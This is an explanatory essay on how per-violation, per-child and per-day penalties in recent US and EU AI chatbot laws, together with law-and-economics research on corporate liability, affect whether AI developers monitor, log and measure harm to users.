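# How fines and lawsuits shape what AI developers measure and log

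## What can an AI developer be fined or sued for, and what can it choose to record?

A growing number of laws let governments fine companies that build and run AI systems and, in some places, let injured users sue them. Many of the new American statutes concern chatbots and set an amount owed for each violation, each affected person or each day a failure lasts. The companies also hold nearly all the evidence of how their products affect people. They store users' conversations and, with few exceptions, decide which ones anyone examines, how long to keep them and what to count. Liability can therefore affect how much a developer learns about its product, as well as how safe it makes it.

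A companion chatbot can keep up a human-like relationship with its user over many conversations. The company that runs one can use a classifier, a model that reads each message and flags talk of suicide. If it does, it has to decide whether to store the flags and for how long. It can then measure how many users talk about suicide in a given week and how often the chatbot made things worse. This work could help the company prevent a death, but it would also produce documents that a prosecutor or a bereaved family's lawyer could later put before a jury.

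### Where a developer can look, and what record it leaves

Monitoring means looking for harm in a system's use, by automatic classifiers, human review, surveys or tests. Logging means keeping a record of what a system and its users did, for a set time. A firm can do one without the other. For example, one firm's classifier might interrupt a conversation to show a hotline number without keeping any record of it, while another firm might keep every transcript for a year without anyone reading them.

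A developer can first check its model before release, by having testers run simulated conversations and grade the answers. The dated results show what the firm knew at launch. California will soon require some of this under SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that he had received tips from ChatGPT before his death. From July 1, 2027, the enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, requires operators to document a risk assessment before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must summarize "the results of any evaluation of each covered harm" and describe the methods. The enacted text omits two requirements from an earlier version, which the California Assembly Committee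 on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes in its July analysis, *SB 1119* (2026). Operators would have had to assess the likelihood of harm to users and consider data from actual use.

Once the product is live, classifiers produce scores and flags, each tied to an account and a time. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. All twelve require a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, so operators there must detect such users in some way. Operators can still largely choose how sensitive to make the classifier and what to do with its output.

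Next, a human reviewer reads a flagged conversation and marks it as a real crisis or a false alarm. The reviewer's note is the record, and it matters legally because an employee has now read the message.

SB 1119 requires an operator to keep a child's self-harm conversations for at least three years, but only once it has notified a parent of a threat or knows that the child died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. An operator that finds a credible and imminent threat may instead give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, without notifying the parent. If it does so and never learns what happened next, this clause does not appear to require it to keep the conversations.

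A prevalence estimate is a firm's own figure for the share of users or conversations affected by a harm. If reviewers read a random sample of 10,000 conversations and find 12 in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, the estimate is 0.12%, or about 6,000 of every five million weekly conversations. The sampling is inexpensive, but it leaves a company that had known of only a dozen such conversations with a written estimate of thousands.

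California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's first companion chatbot law, requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals they issued. Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires a similar public count. Both counts are of referrals, so one user may add forty to the total in a month, and a user the classifier misses adds none. A firm that improves its classifier will therefore probably report a higher number. SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which is closer to requiring them to measure how common it is among users. But the law limits the annual report to the referral count and the firm's protocols, so the report would not include a measured rate.

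The last occasion is the incident investigation. After a complaint or a death, staff collect the transcripts, the flags and the model version, and write an account of what went wrong, often including who they think was at fault. A related exercise is the self-audit, in which a firm searches for its own violations or for harms its product causes, for example by checking last quarter's conversations with minors against its rules.

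Documents from any of these stages may have to be disclosed in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must give the other its relevant records. The main protection is attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications made to obtain legal advice out of discovery. An email asking a company's lawyer whether the company must report a death is privileged, but the chat transcript attached to it is not, because the transcript existed before anyone asked for advice.

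### The parts of a penalty

Statutes differ in how they set the sum a developer may owe. The sum depends mainly on the penalty amount, how violations are counted, the developer's mental state, who enforces the statute, and any reduction for firms that correct their own violations.

The amount a law sets can be a maximum, as with most fines, or a minimum. California's SB 243 and Oregon's SB 1546 set a minimum through statutory damages, a fixed sum per violation that a user can claim without proving the size of the loss. A user who can show an injury but cannot put a price on it may still claim $1,000 per violation, and a user with larger losses can claim those instead.

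The total penalty depends on whether the law counts people, days or violations. A per-person penalty is a fine or damages award multiplied by the number of people affected. SB 1119 sets one of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A per-day penalty is a fine multiplied by the number of days a violation lasts. New York's companion law sets one of up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025). Many statutes count only "violations". Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out that Oregon's law never defines the word, so each instance of noncompliance could lead to a separate claim. California's SB 243 doesn't define it either.

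To see how much these units differ, suppose a company's crisis protocol fails for 30 days, and in each state 400 children write about suicide in that time, get no referral and come to harm.

- In New York the ceiling is 30 × $15,000 = $450,000. It would be the same for four children or four thousand.
- Under SB 1119 the ceiling for negligence, at one violation per child, is 400 × $5,000 = $2 million, and $6 million if the violation was intentional.
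- Under SB 243 or the Oregon law, the statutory minimum is $400,000 if each child counts as one violation. If each child had five unanswered conversations and a court counted every one, it is $2 million.

To work out the New York figure, a prosecutor needs the dates of the failure. The California figure depends on how many children the failure reached, which the developer is usually best placed to establish. Penalties can be much higher. Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026) describes a law, signed on the same day as SB 1119, that penalizes large social media companies whose negligence harms children up to $1 million per child, or up to $400 million for 400 children.

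Mental state, meaning what the firm knew or intended, is the part most directly tied to monitoring. Actual knowledge is what a firm knew, such as a user's age that a reviewer read in a message. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a firm as knowing because a reasonable firm would have known it. The early chatbot laws differ on which kind they require. Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that the special duties toward minors in California's SB 243 apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor, while Oregon's apply when it "knows or has reason to believe" so. If a user writes every evening about eighth-grade homework and no employee opens the conversations, the Oregon duties would probably arise and the California ones probably would not. SB 1119 drops California's actual-knowledge test and requires operators either to determine users' ages or to give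 everyone the protections meant for children.

A firm might also decide not to find out. Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one believes is probably true, and courts often treat it as knowledge. A standard example is an executive who suspects that many users are twelve and cancels an age survey for fear of the answer.

Who may enforce a law affects how likely a claim is. A private right of action lets injured people sue under a statute without waiting for a government body to act. Oregon's AI companion law relies entirely on such suits, and the attorney general has no enforcement role, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon’s New AI Companion Law*. New York instead leaves enforcement to its attorney general and gives injured people no right to sue under its law. Under SB 1119, public prosecutors collect the per-child penalties, while injured children and their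 parents can sue for actual damages. Financial harm must meet a $1,000 threshold, and emotional harm must involve serious distress.

Washington's HB 2225 also looks like a mixed system, since both the attorney general and private plaintiffs can enforce it, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. Private suits are limited, though, because HB 2225 uses the remedies in the state's Consumer Protection Act. In *Montes v. SPARC Group LLC*, Gordon McCloud (2026) wrote for the Washington Supreme Court that only economic losses support a private suit under that Act. Personal injury and mental distress, the harms people most fear from a companion chatbot, do not qualify.

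A law may also reward self-correction through a safe harbor, which removes or lowers liability for a company that meets stated conditions. Texas offers a defense to companies that discover their own violations by testing. SB 243, SB 1119 and Oregon's SB 1546 have no such safe harbor, though courts applying SB 1119 can set a penalty below the maximum.

### The statutes side by side

The table adds four broader laws to the companion chatbot statutes. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most advanced models, and mainly concern published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. Texas's TRAIGA bans certain uses of AI, such as building a system intended to incite self-harm. The European Union's AI Act applies across the whole industry. The Washington figures come from *RCW 19.86.140* and the same Act's section on private suits, both published by the Washington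 State Legislature.

| Law and start date | Amount | Unit of count | Mental state | Who enforces | Credit for self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (January 2026) | Actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater | Violation | None in general; actual knowledge for duties to minors | Injured users | None |
| California SB 1119 (main duties July 2027) | Up to $5,000 or $15,000; actual damages in private suits | Affected child, for each violation | Negligence for the lower fine, intent for the higher | Public prosecutors; injured children | None |
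| Oregon SB 1546 (January 2027) | Actual damages or $1,000, whichever is greater | Violation | None in general; "reason to believe" for duties to minors | Injured users | None |
| Washington HB 2225 (January 2027) | Fine up to $7,500; actual damages in private suits, which a court may triple, with a $25,000 cap on the increased award | Violation | None in general; knowledge, or a product directed to minors, for duties to minors | Attorney general; users with economic losses | None |
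| New York companion law (November 2025) | Up to $15,000 | Day | None stated | Attorney general | None stated |
| California SB 53 (January 2026) | Up to $1 million, by severity | Violation | None in general | Attorney general | None |
| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeats | Violation | None in general | Attorney general | None |
| Texas TRAIGA (January 2026) | $10,000–$12,000 if curable, $80,000–$200,000 if not; $2,000–$40,000 a day if it continues | Violation and day | Intent, for most bans | Attorney general | 60 days to cure; self-discovery defense |
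| EU AI Act (in stages from 2025) | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches | Company turnover | Intent or negligence affects the size | National authorities; European Commission for general-purpose models | Mitigation can reduce the fine |

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 targets discrimination by automated decision systems. Its start date has already moved once. In April 2026, Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) listed June 30, 2026 as the start date for the main provisions.

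SB 1119's maximum of $5,000 per affected child reaches SB 53's maximum of $1 million when 200 children are affected. In Europe, a company with €10 billion in turnover can be fined up to €300 million for most breaches, regardless of how many users they affected, although regulators may consider that number when they set the fine.

A developer can also owe damages beyond these sums, because SB 243 and SB 1119 both leave other legal claims intact. A family can still sue for negligence or wrongful death, where a jury sets the damages. A social media settlement gives an idea of what large claims can cost. The Associated Press reports that Meta agreed in 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by 29 states that it had deliberately designed features to addict children.

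### Two predictions

One prediction is that penalties of this kind make developers look harder for risks. A firm that pays for each injury saves money by preventing injuries, and it has to find the risks first. Test results and review notes may also help it show that it took reasonable care. Orrick expects private suits "may drive more rigorous compliance practices".

The same documents can also lead to the opposite prediction, that cautious companies will test for less and delete records sooner. An opponent can use a prevalence estimate to multiply a per-person penalty, and an internal warning that managers ignored can help turn a $5,000 violation into a $15,000 one. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* (2026) forecasts that suits for statutory damages will move companies from "monitor and respond" to "prevent or pay", but that phrase doesn't specify how much monitoring would remain. Both forecasts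 come from law firms advising clients, and neither is based on data about what developers have done. They could both be right about the same company if it runs the suicide classifier that the companion laws require but never works out how many people the flags represent.

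## When does looking for harm raise a firm's expected liability?

Both predictions can come true, because a firm that looks for harm usually harms fewer people but becomes more likely to pay for the harm that remains. Legal economists studied this problem in the 1990s, focusing on crimes by employees. Under American law, a company is generally liable for a crime that an employee commits on the job, even if the company had forbidden it and later reported it. Arlen (1994) argued in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* that this rule can discourage companies from looking for such crimes.

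Arlen argues that a company that monitors its employees will deter some of them from committing crimes, because they expect to get caught. Others will commit crimes anyway, and the company now holds audit reports and witness statements that prosecutors can use. It has fewer crimes to answer for but a higher chance of punishment for each one. If the chance of punishment rises by a larger factor than the number of crimes falls, the company has paid for a monitoring program that leaves it worse off. *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Arlen, 2012) draws the policy lesson that firms will not detect crimes, report them or cooperate with prosecutors unless doing so lowers their expected sanction, which is the sanction multiplied by the chance of incurring it.

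The argument needs adjusting for AI developers because a classifier that reads a chatbot's messages protects users only if the developer acts on the flags, for example by interrupting the conversation or retraining the model. Employees, by contrast, may behave better simply because someone is watching them. A developer that monitors messages but ignores the flags becomes more likely to be punished without reducing harm.

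### The condition in numbers

Suppose that a product harms h users, that the company has a chance p of paying for each of them, and that the fine is F per user. Its expected liability is h × p × F. Let h₀ and p₀ be the values for a company that does not monitor, h₁ and p₁ the values for one that does, and c the cost of monitoring. A company that cares only about its costs will monitor only if

h₁ × p₁ × F + c < h₀ × p₀ × F.

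In an invented example, a chatbot harms 1,000 users a year. Few of them trace the harm to the company, so it has a 5% chance of paying for each case. Monitoring helps the company fix enough problems to cut the number harmed to 600, but the resulting flags and review notes raise its chance of paying for each case to 30%. The table leaves out c.

| Case | Users harmed | Chance of sanction | Fine per user | Expected liability |
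|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 1,000 | 5% | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Monitoring | 600 | 30% | $1,000 | $180,000 |
| No monitoring, tenfold fine | 1,000 | 5% | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| Monitoring, tenfold fine | 600 | 30% | $10,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Monitoring, fine cut by 75% | 600 | 30% | $250 | $45,000 |

Monitoring spares 400 people but adds $130,000 to the company's expected bill. If a legislature responds by multiplying the fine by ten, the gap grows to $1.3 million. Raising the fine for every company cannot change which side of the inequality is larger, because F appears on both sides. Cutting the fine by 75% only for companies that monitored would lower their expected liability to $45,000, which is $5,000 less than if they had not monitored. Monitoring would then save the company money as long as it cost less than $5,000.

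Without a cut, the company's monitoring would have to reduce the number of harmed users much further, to below 167 at a 30% chance of sanction. If it can only reduce the number to 600, the chance of sanction must stay below about 8.3%.

Higher fines can also work as their supporters hope. Suppose monitoring raises the chance of sanction only to 8%. Expected liability falls from $50,000 to $48,000, which would not justify a program costing $10,000. With a tenfold fine the saving is $20,000, and the program is worth buying. So a larger fine strengthens whichever incentive the company already has. A legislator who wants to know what a per-person penalty will do to monitoring therefore needs an idea of how much p rises when a developer looks, and that is very hard to measure because nobody has a count of the harms that went undetected. (If the law counts days instead of people, h becomes the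 length of the failure, and the effect of looking can change again.)

### Why full liability would solve the problem

Two years before Arlen's article, Shavell (1992) reached a more hopeful result in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, it has the right incentive to learn about risk.

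A company that always pays for the harm it causes can save money by looking for harm first. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that a new feature will cause $200,000 of harm. A $10,000 test would show whether it will, and a fix would cost $50,000. If the company does nothing, it expects to pay $100,000. If it fixes the feature without testing, it pays $50,000 for a fix that may be unnecessary. If it tests first and fixes the feature only when necessary, it expects to pay $10,000 plus half of $50,000, or $35,000, so it will run the test.

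If victims recover damages only 5% of the time, doing nothing costs the company $5,000 on average, which is less than the price of the test. If a victim could later use a bad result in a lawsuit, testing also raises the company's expected liability. The two articles are compatible because Shavell's result holds when a firm pays in full whether or not it looked for harm, while Arlen's problem arises when a firm that didn't look usually avoids paying.

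Harm from a chatbot is often closer to the case where the firm escapes liability. A user who slowly becomes more isolated over six months of conversations may never think of the chatbot as a cause, and a relative who suspects it still has to prove the connection. By contrast, a judge who looks up a fabricated legal citation finds out at once that it is fake.

### Prevention that leaves no record

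Only some of what a company does about harm makes punishment more likely. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, distinguish preventive measures from policing measures. Preventive measures, such as financial controls that stop an employee from moving money, make wrongdoing harder or less rewarding without affecting the chance of a sanction. Policing measures, such as audits, investigations and reports to the government, raise that chance.

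Ordinary strict liability gives firms good reason to take preventive measures. If the company in the example cut the number of harmed users from 1,000 to 600 while the chance of sanction stayed at 5%, its expected liability would fall from $50,000 to $30,000. The classifier that shows a hotline number and keeps no record would have roughly this effect. Estimating prevalence from a sample of conversations and keeping a reviewer's notes are policing measures.

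A developer that fears liability might therefore do a fair amount for its users but write down very little. Users would be better off than if it did nothing, but the developer would have trouble telling whether its efforts worked. For example, if the classifier misses most users who write in slang, someone has to read a sample of unflagged conversations to find out, and that creates a record of how many users the company failed to help.

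### Smaller sanctions for firms that look

Arlen and Kraakman conclude that the best general solution is a "composite" regime, in which the law sets a high penalty but reduces it for firms that meet certain duties, such as monitoring for, investigating and reporting violations. The 75% cut in the table works this way. In that example, if the reduction were smaller than about 72%, a company that monitored would still expect to pay more than one that did not.

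A firm that met all its duties would still pay a reduced fine, equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. Suppose the harm to each user is worth $250. At a 30% chance of sanction, the reduced fine would be about $833 per user, so the firm would pay on average for all the harm it causes, or $150,000 for 600 users. To make monitoring cheaper than not monitoring, the fine for a firm that did not monitor would have to exceed $3,000 per user, and be somewhat higher once the cost of monitoring is included. If a firm owed nothing after meeting its duties, it could ignore the 600 people it still harmed when deciding how widely to offer the product. Guerrero and Innes found a similar pattern in pollution data from American states. Limited protections for firms that audited themselves tended to reduce pollution, while sweeping immunity raised it.

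The composite regime can also make a company's promise to investigate every serious incident more believable. The company may be sincere when it makes the promise, but once an incident happens, the harm is already done, and an investigation costs money and produces evidence. Arlen and Kraakman point out that employees may doubt the promise for this reason, and that liability can give the firm a reason to keep it.

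Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, work out how far the sanction must be reduced to get a firm to report a violation it already knows about. If the full sanction is s and the chance of detection is p, a violator who stays silent pays p × s on average, and will report if the sanction for reporting is no higher. If the law sets the reduced sanction at exactly p × s, a violation costs the violator the same on average as before, so the law deters as many violations as it did. The authority saves the cost of investigating those who report, although it must keep checking those who don't. Violators who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known sum instead of risking the full sanction.

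The company that monitored and knows of 600 harmed users faces a 30% chance of a $1,000 fine for each. It will report them if the reduced fine is $300 or less per user. But a $300 fine would not have persuaded it to start monitoring, because reporting 600 users would cost $180,000, while staying ignorant would have cost $50,000. The company will both monitor and report only if the fine for a reported user is below about $83, even if monitoring is free. A law could therefore reduce fines enough to get firms to report the harm they already know about, but far too little to get them to look for more.

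Kaplow and Shavell's model assumes that everyone knows what they have done, but they acknowledge in passing that some real violators do not, such as a firm unaware that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. They also thought that the penalty reductions offered in practice were often too small to make reporting worthwhile. Arlen made a similar complaint in 2012 about the federal sentencing guidelines for organizations, which offer the smallest percentage reductions to large firms whose managers were involved in the crime, even though prosecutors often cannot uncover those crimes without the firm's help.

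Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, consider firms that do not yet know whether they are causing harm. Commentators had suggested that companies audited their own pollution too rarely because they feared that others would use the findings against them. Pfaff and Sanchirico treat this as a two-part problem, since a firm needs a reason to test and then a reason to correct what it finds. A low fine for anything that an audit uncovers makes testing safer, but it also gives the firm less reason to fix the problem. They show that conventional remedies are inadequate and propose making the fine depend on how much effort the firm put into investigating.

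California's SB 1119 has no such provision, and its two penalty levels could make monitoring raise a company's expected liability. With the example's numbers and the bill's maximum of $5,000 per child for negligence, a company that never looked expects to pay at most $250,000. If the company monitored, left 600 children at risk, and a court took its review notes as proof that the violations were intentional, the expected penalty would be $2.7 million, at $15,000 per child and a 30% chance of sanction. Courts can set lower penalties and might credit an honest effort, but the company cannot count on that when it decides whether to start monitoring.

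### Penalties that a firm can suffer only once

In the cases so far, each harmed user adds to what the firm owes, but some penalties are so large that the first one destroys the firm. In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, of obstructing justice by destroying documents about the energy company Enron. The firm collapsed, and 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

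Hamdani and Klement (2008) argue in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* that the threat of a penalty that would put a firm out of business can lead it to monitor less. Most large organizations can reduce misconduct but cannot eliminate it. If a single violation can end the firm, a program that prevents some violations and misses others may barely improve the firm's chance of survival.

Suppose each violation has a separate 5% chance of coming to light, and the first to do so bankrupts the company. With 100 violations, the company has a 99.4% chance of bankruptcy. If monitoring cuts the number to 60, the chance is still 95.4%, only four percentage points lower. Under an ordinary fine for each violation, with the chance of detection unchanged, the same effort would have cut expected liability by 40%. The problem is much smaller when violations are rare. Going from five to three lowers the chance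 of bankruptcy from about 23% to 14%, and most owners would pay a good deal for that reduction.

A chatbot with millions of users will probably have many harmful conversations, so a per-person penalty could ruin a small developer. Once the total exceeds the company's assets, its shareholders lose nothing more when additional users are harmed. Hamdani and Klement recommend relying more on purely financial penalties and reserving criminal liability for firms in which wrongdoing is pervasive. Under that standard, a company with a few isolated violations would survive and still have a reason to prevent more, provided it could pay its fines.

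### Do real companies behave this way?

In *Crime and the Corporation*, Coffee (2022) doubts that harsh penalties make companies monitor less, mainly because he thinks companies rarely face them. He cites the legal scholar Brandon Garrett's finding that fines on convicted public companies between 2001 and 2012 averaged 0.04% of their market value. For a company worth $100 billion, that is $40 million. When the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, the company's shares rose 1.8% on the day of the announcement. Standard Chartered, a British bank, gained about $7 billion by breaking American sanctions on Iran, and paid $674 million in penalties. Coffee calculates that if the authorities had a one in four chance of catching such conduct, the penalty would have to be $28 billion to cancel the gain.

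Companies have kept monitoring for misconduct. After federal guidelines began offering lower fines in 1991 for firms with compliance programs, public companies rushed to adopt them. The business scholar Eugene Soltes studied the internal records of several large multinationals and found at least two recorded instances of misconduct per company per week, far more than appears in public enforcement data. Companies were much less willing to report misconduct than to look for it. Of more than 3,000 organizations sentenced under the guidelines, only five received credit for turning themselves in.

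This is good evidence against the idea that fear of fines stops large companies from looking at all. It is less relevant to Arlen's condition, which doesn't depend on the fine being large. The pattern fits her account fairly well. Adopting a compliance program makes sense because it can be cheap and, by some estimates, the various credits can lower a fine by as much as 95%. But reporting a crime that nobody else knows about exposes the firm to a fine it would probably have escaped.

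Despite this dispute, Coffee and Arlen also share a policy goal. Arlen (2022), in *Countering Capture*, defends corporate criminal liability and wants it designed so that companies detect wrongdoing, report it and hand over evidence against the people responsible. Coffee wants this too, but he differs over credit for compliance programs, which come up at sentencing only after they have failed to prevent a crime. He would tie that credit to real cooperation and offer more for self-reporting. Under AI laws, the same disagreement would be over whether a developer deserves a lower penalty for having a monitoring policy or only for disclosing what it found.

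Coffee also points out that shareholders bear the fine, but they usually don't decide how closely the company looks for harm. Senior managers face little personal risk as long as they can plausibly deny knowing about the harm, and Coffee writes that for them "ignorance is bliss". A manager might therefore avoid a study that would save the company money, because the results would make it harder for her to deny knowing. He proposes restricting bonuses and stock awards across the senior management of a convicted company, so that the whole group loses money if it fails to monitor.

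Coffee notes that a firm's share price tends to fall when news of a likely prosecution first breaks, and that this loss can exceed the fine. Fear of bad publicity therefore gives a firm a strong reason to prevent harm. But bad publicity, like a fine, follows only if the harm is discovered, so it adds to F on both sides of the inequality and strengthens whichever incentive the firm already has. A firm that is better off not looking will start looking only if customers think sufficiently better of firms that do.

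### The commercial value of knowing

Companies also monitor for reasons unrelated to liability. A developer that reads its users' conversations learns which answers annoy them, which features they use and why they leave. Some of this reading also uncovers harm. If v is the value of this knowledge to the business, monitoring pays when h₁ × p₁ × F + c − v is less than h₀ × p₀ × F.

In the example, v would have to exceed $130,000 plus the cost of the program, which could be a small sum for a successful product. If the fine rose tenfold, v would have to exceed $1.3 million, so a large increase could lead a company to end monitoring it had been doing for commercial reasons. This is the only case in the example where the size of the fine alone can stop a company from looking for harm.

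The firm may also be able to collect useful data without learning about harm that could increase its liability. For example, it can measure how long people talk to the chatbot each evening without checking whether the heaviest users are becoming depressed. The commercial value of data is therefore a better reason to expect developers to collect it than to expect them to check it for signs of harm.

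### Leaks and outside evidence

Not looking for harm protects a company only until someone else finds it. A parent can find a transcript on a child's phone, a journalist can test the chatbot by posing as a teenager, and a doctor may notice that several patients mention the same product. Such discoveries raise p₀, the chance that a company pays even though it never looked.

If p₀ in the example rises from 5% to 20%, expected liability without monitoring rises to $200,000, and monitoring becomes cheaper at $180,000. The two options cost the same when p₀ is 18%. Better outside evidence can therefore improve a developer's incentives without any change in the fine, provided that it covers harm at companies that did not look for it.

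Leaks are less reliable in this respect, because an employee who takes documents to a newspaper will find more to take at a company that studied the problem. If outside evidence and leaks together raise both chances by 15 percentage points, to 20% and 45%, expected liability is $200,000 without monitoring and $270,000 with it, so the company still prefers not to look. After an internal study leaks, other companies may conclude that the authorities will eventually catch up with them, but they may also decide not to commission studies.

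### When the user does the monitoring

Both the developer and the user of an AI system can check it. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who pays to use a system that may hallucinate, that is, produce plausible output with no sound basis. When the system recommends a risky treatment, the doctor can follow the advice or check it first. Checking has a cost and may miss a hallucination. The developer can spend money to make the system more accurate, but the doctor cannot see how much it spent.

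If the doctor must compensate injured patients, she has the right incentive to check. The developer then has no reason to improve the system, because it will not pay for injuries and cannot charge more for accuracy that nobody can observe. If the developer must pay, it invests in improving the system, but the doctor no longer checks efficiently and often checks too little. De Chiara and colleagues find that making the doctor liable can produce the larger total benefit only if it causes her to check.

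A liable doctor may stop checking a system's recommendations as the system improves. With the values used in the paper's plots, she checks a favorable recommendation when the chance that the system is reliable is between about 14% and 89%. Below that range, she would not act on the recommendation even after checking it. Above it, she trusts the system enough to skip the check, and making the developer liable becomes the better rule because it at least leads to further improvements. A doctor who is not liable never checks in this example, but she sometimes would if she cared more about her reputation, even if the developer paid for the harm.

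The model also covers a rule under which the developer pays only if the doctor checked the advice. The doctor then checks too much, partly to shift liability to the developer. If a court can confirm that she checked but not what she found, and she cares little about her reputation, she may go ahead with the treatment even after finding the advice baseless. A safe harbor for developers could fail in a similar way if it rewarded them for running tests regardless of the results.

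Arlen's argument depends on checking making a lawsuit more likely to succeed against someone who would otherwise have escaped liability. De Chiara and colleagues leave this effect out of their model. Their results apply most naturally to hospitals, law firms and other businesses that use a system built by someone else, and are less useful for predicting what the builder will record.

### Chosen ignorance in the laboratory

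Some people avoid learning about harm even when nobody can fine them for it. In the basic version of an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, participants could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About 74% chose the equal split.

In another version, participants could see that one option paid them $6 and the other $5, but not what the stranger would get. Half the time the payments were the same as before. The other half, the $6 option was also better for the stranger. Participants could click a button to find out for free which case they were in, but 44% did not. Among participants for whom the $6 option left the stranger with $1, only 38% chose the equal split. Many apparently preferred to take the extra dollar without knowing whether it hurt anyone.

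*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined 22 studies of this kind, with 6,531 participants in total. When people could avoid learning how their choice affected others, 40% did so. Participants chose altruistically 15.6 percentage points less often when they could remain ignorant than when the experimenters told them the consequences.

These results are weak evidence about firms. The participants were individuals deciding alone about a few dollars, with only their conscience or self-image to protect. They could learn the truth with one click, whereas a team may need several weeks to estimate how common a harm is. A company also divides the decision among many people, so a lawyer may stop a measurement that an engineer started out of curiosity. The experiments are better evidence about a single manager with an unread safety report, and they suggest that removing her legal risk would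 not always get her to read it.

Vu and colleagues also found that participants who chose to learn the consequences acted more generously than those the experimenters simply told, probably in part because generous people are more willing to find out. Similarly, if developers that measure harm turn out to have safer products, part of the reason may be that more careful companies are more likely to measure.

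## Can a firm escape liability by not knowing?

A manager who leaves a safety report unread protects her company only if what the company knew affects its liability. Legal rules fall roughly into four groups on this point.

Under strict liability, ignorance is no defense, because a company pays even if it was careful. Under negligence, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care, so ignorance helps only if a reasonable company would not have known either. Where a rule requires actual knowledge, ignorance is often a complete defense. California's SB 243 requires actual knowledge for its duties toward minors, as does federal children's privacy law for services aimed at a general audience. Copyright and child-abuse reporting rules for online platforms also depend heavily on what the platform knows.

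Other laws impose larger penalties for deliberate wrongdoing, so not knowing can reduce what a firm pays. Examples include SB 1119's higher fine for intentional violations and punitive damages, which a jury can add to punish a defendant. To win punitive damages from a company in California, a plaintiff usually has to show that an officer, director or managing agent acted with at least a conscious disregard for people's safety. A junior reviewer's note that never reached senior management might not be enough. But a law that penalizes "willful" violations may also cover reckless ones, as the Supreme Court held for the federal credit reporting law in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007).

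### When a court treats blindness as knowledge

A firm that is willfully blind can lose the protection of an actual-knowledge rule. In the leading American case, SEB, a French company, had patented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that its fryer was a copy. He didn't find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began supplying the American market.

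SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing other companies to infringe its patent, a claim that requires knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc., et al. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that willful blindness meets that requirement. To be willfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha's chief executive knew that products made for overseas usually lacked American patent markings. The Court could think of no reason for him to withhold information from the company's lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

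The Supreme Court rejected a lower court's looser test, under which deliberate indifference to a known risk counted as knowledge. A company that knows only of a substantial and unjustified risk is reckless, and one that should have known but didn't is negligent. Justice Kennedy, dissenting, thought even the stricter test went too far, since a person can believe something is probable and still conclude that it is false. State courts reading a state chatbot law don't have to adopt the Supreme Court's test, but it is the most likely starting point.

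The executive who cancels an age survey for fear of the answer probably meets both requirements, while a company that never considered a survey meets neither. Many companies will fall between the two. Suppose a developer's safety team thinks there is a 20% chance that its chatbot encourages eating disorders in long conversations, but the company spends money on something else instead of a test. It knows of a risk, but 20% is hardly a high probability, and declining to pay for a test may not count as a deliberate action to avoid the answer, even though the test might have turned the team's suspicion into a firm belief. A company can therefore avoid a finding of willful blindness if it stops investigating before it strongly suspects a problem.

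### The duty to test

A developer that does not know about a danger can still be liable for negligence, because negligence law also covers what a company should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case about asbestos insulation, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert. They had to keep up with research and test their own products, and more dangerous products required more testing. However, many courts do not accept failure to test as a separate claim. The plaintiff must also show that a proper test would have revealed a defect or a danger that called for a warning.

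A court can find a company's testing inadequate even if its competitors tested no more. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but the court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo and found the owner at fault. The same comparison applies to testing. If a $20,000 test has a 10% chance of revealing a flaw that would cause $1 million of harm, and the flaw is cheap to fix, the test prevents about $100,000 of expected harm. A developer that skipped it would have trouble defending the decision, even if every other developer had skipped it too.

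### Do developers have the least reason to foresee harm?

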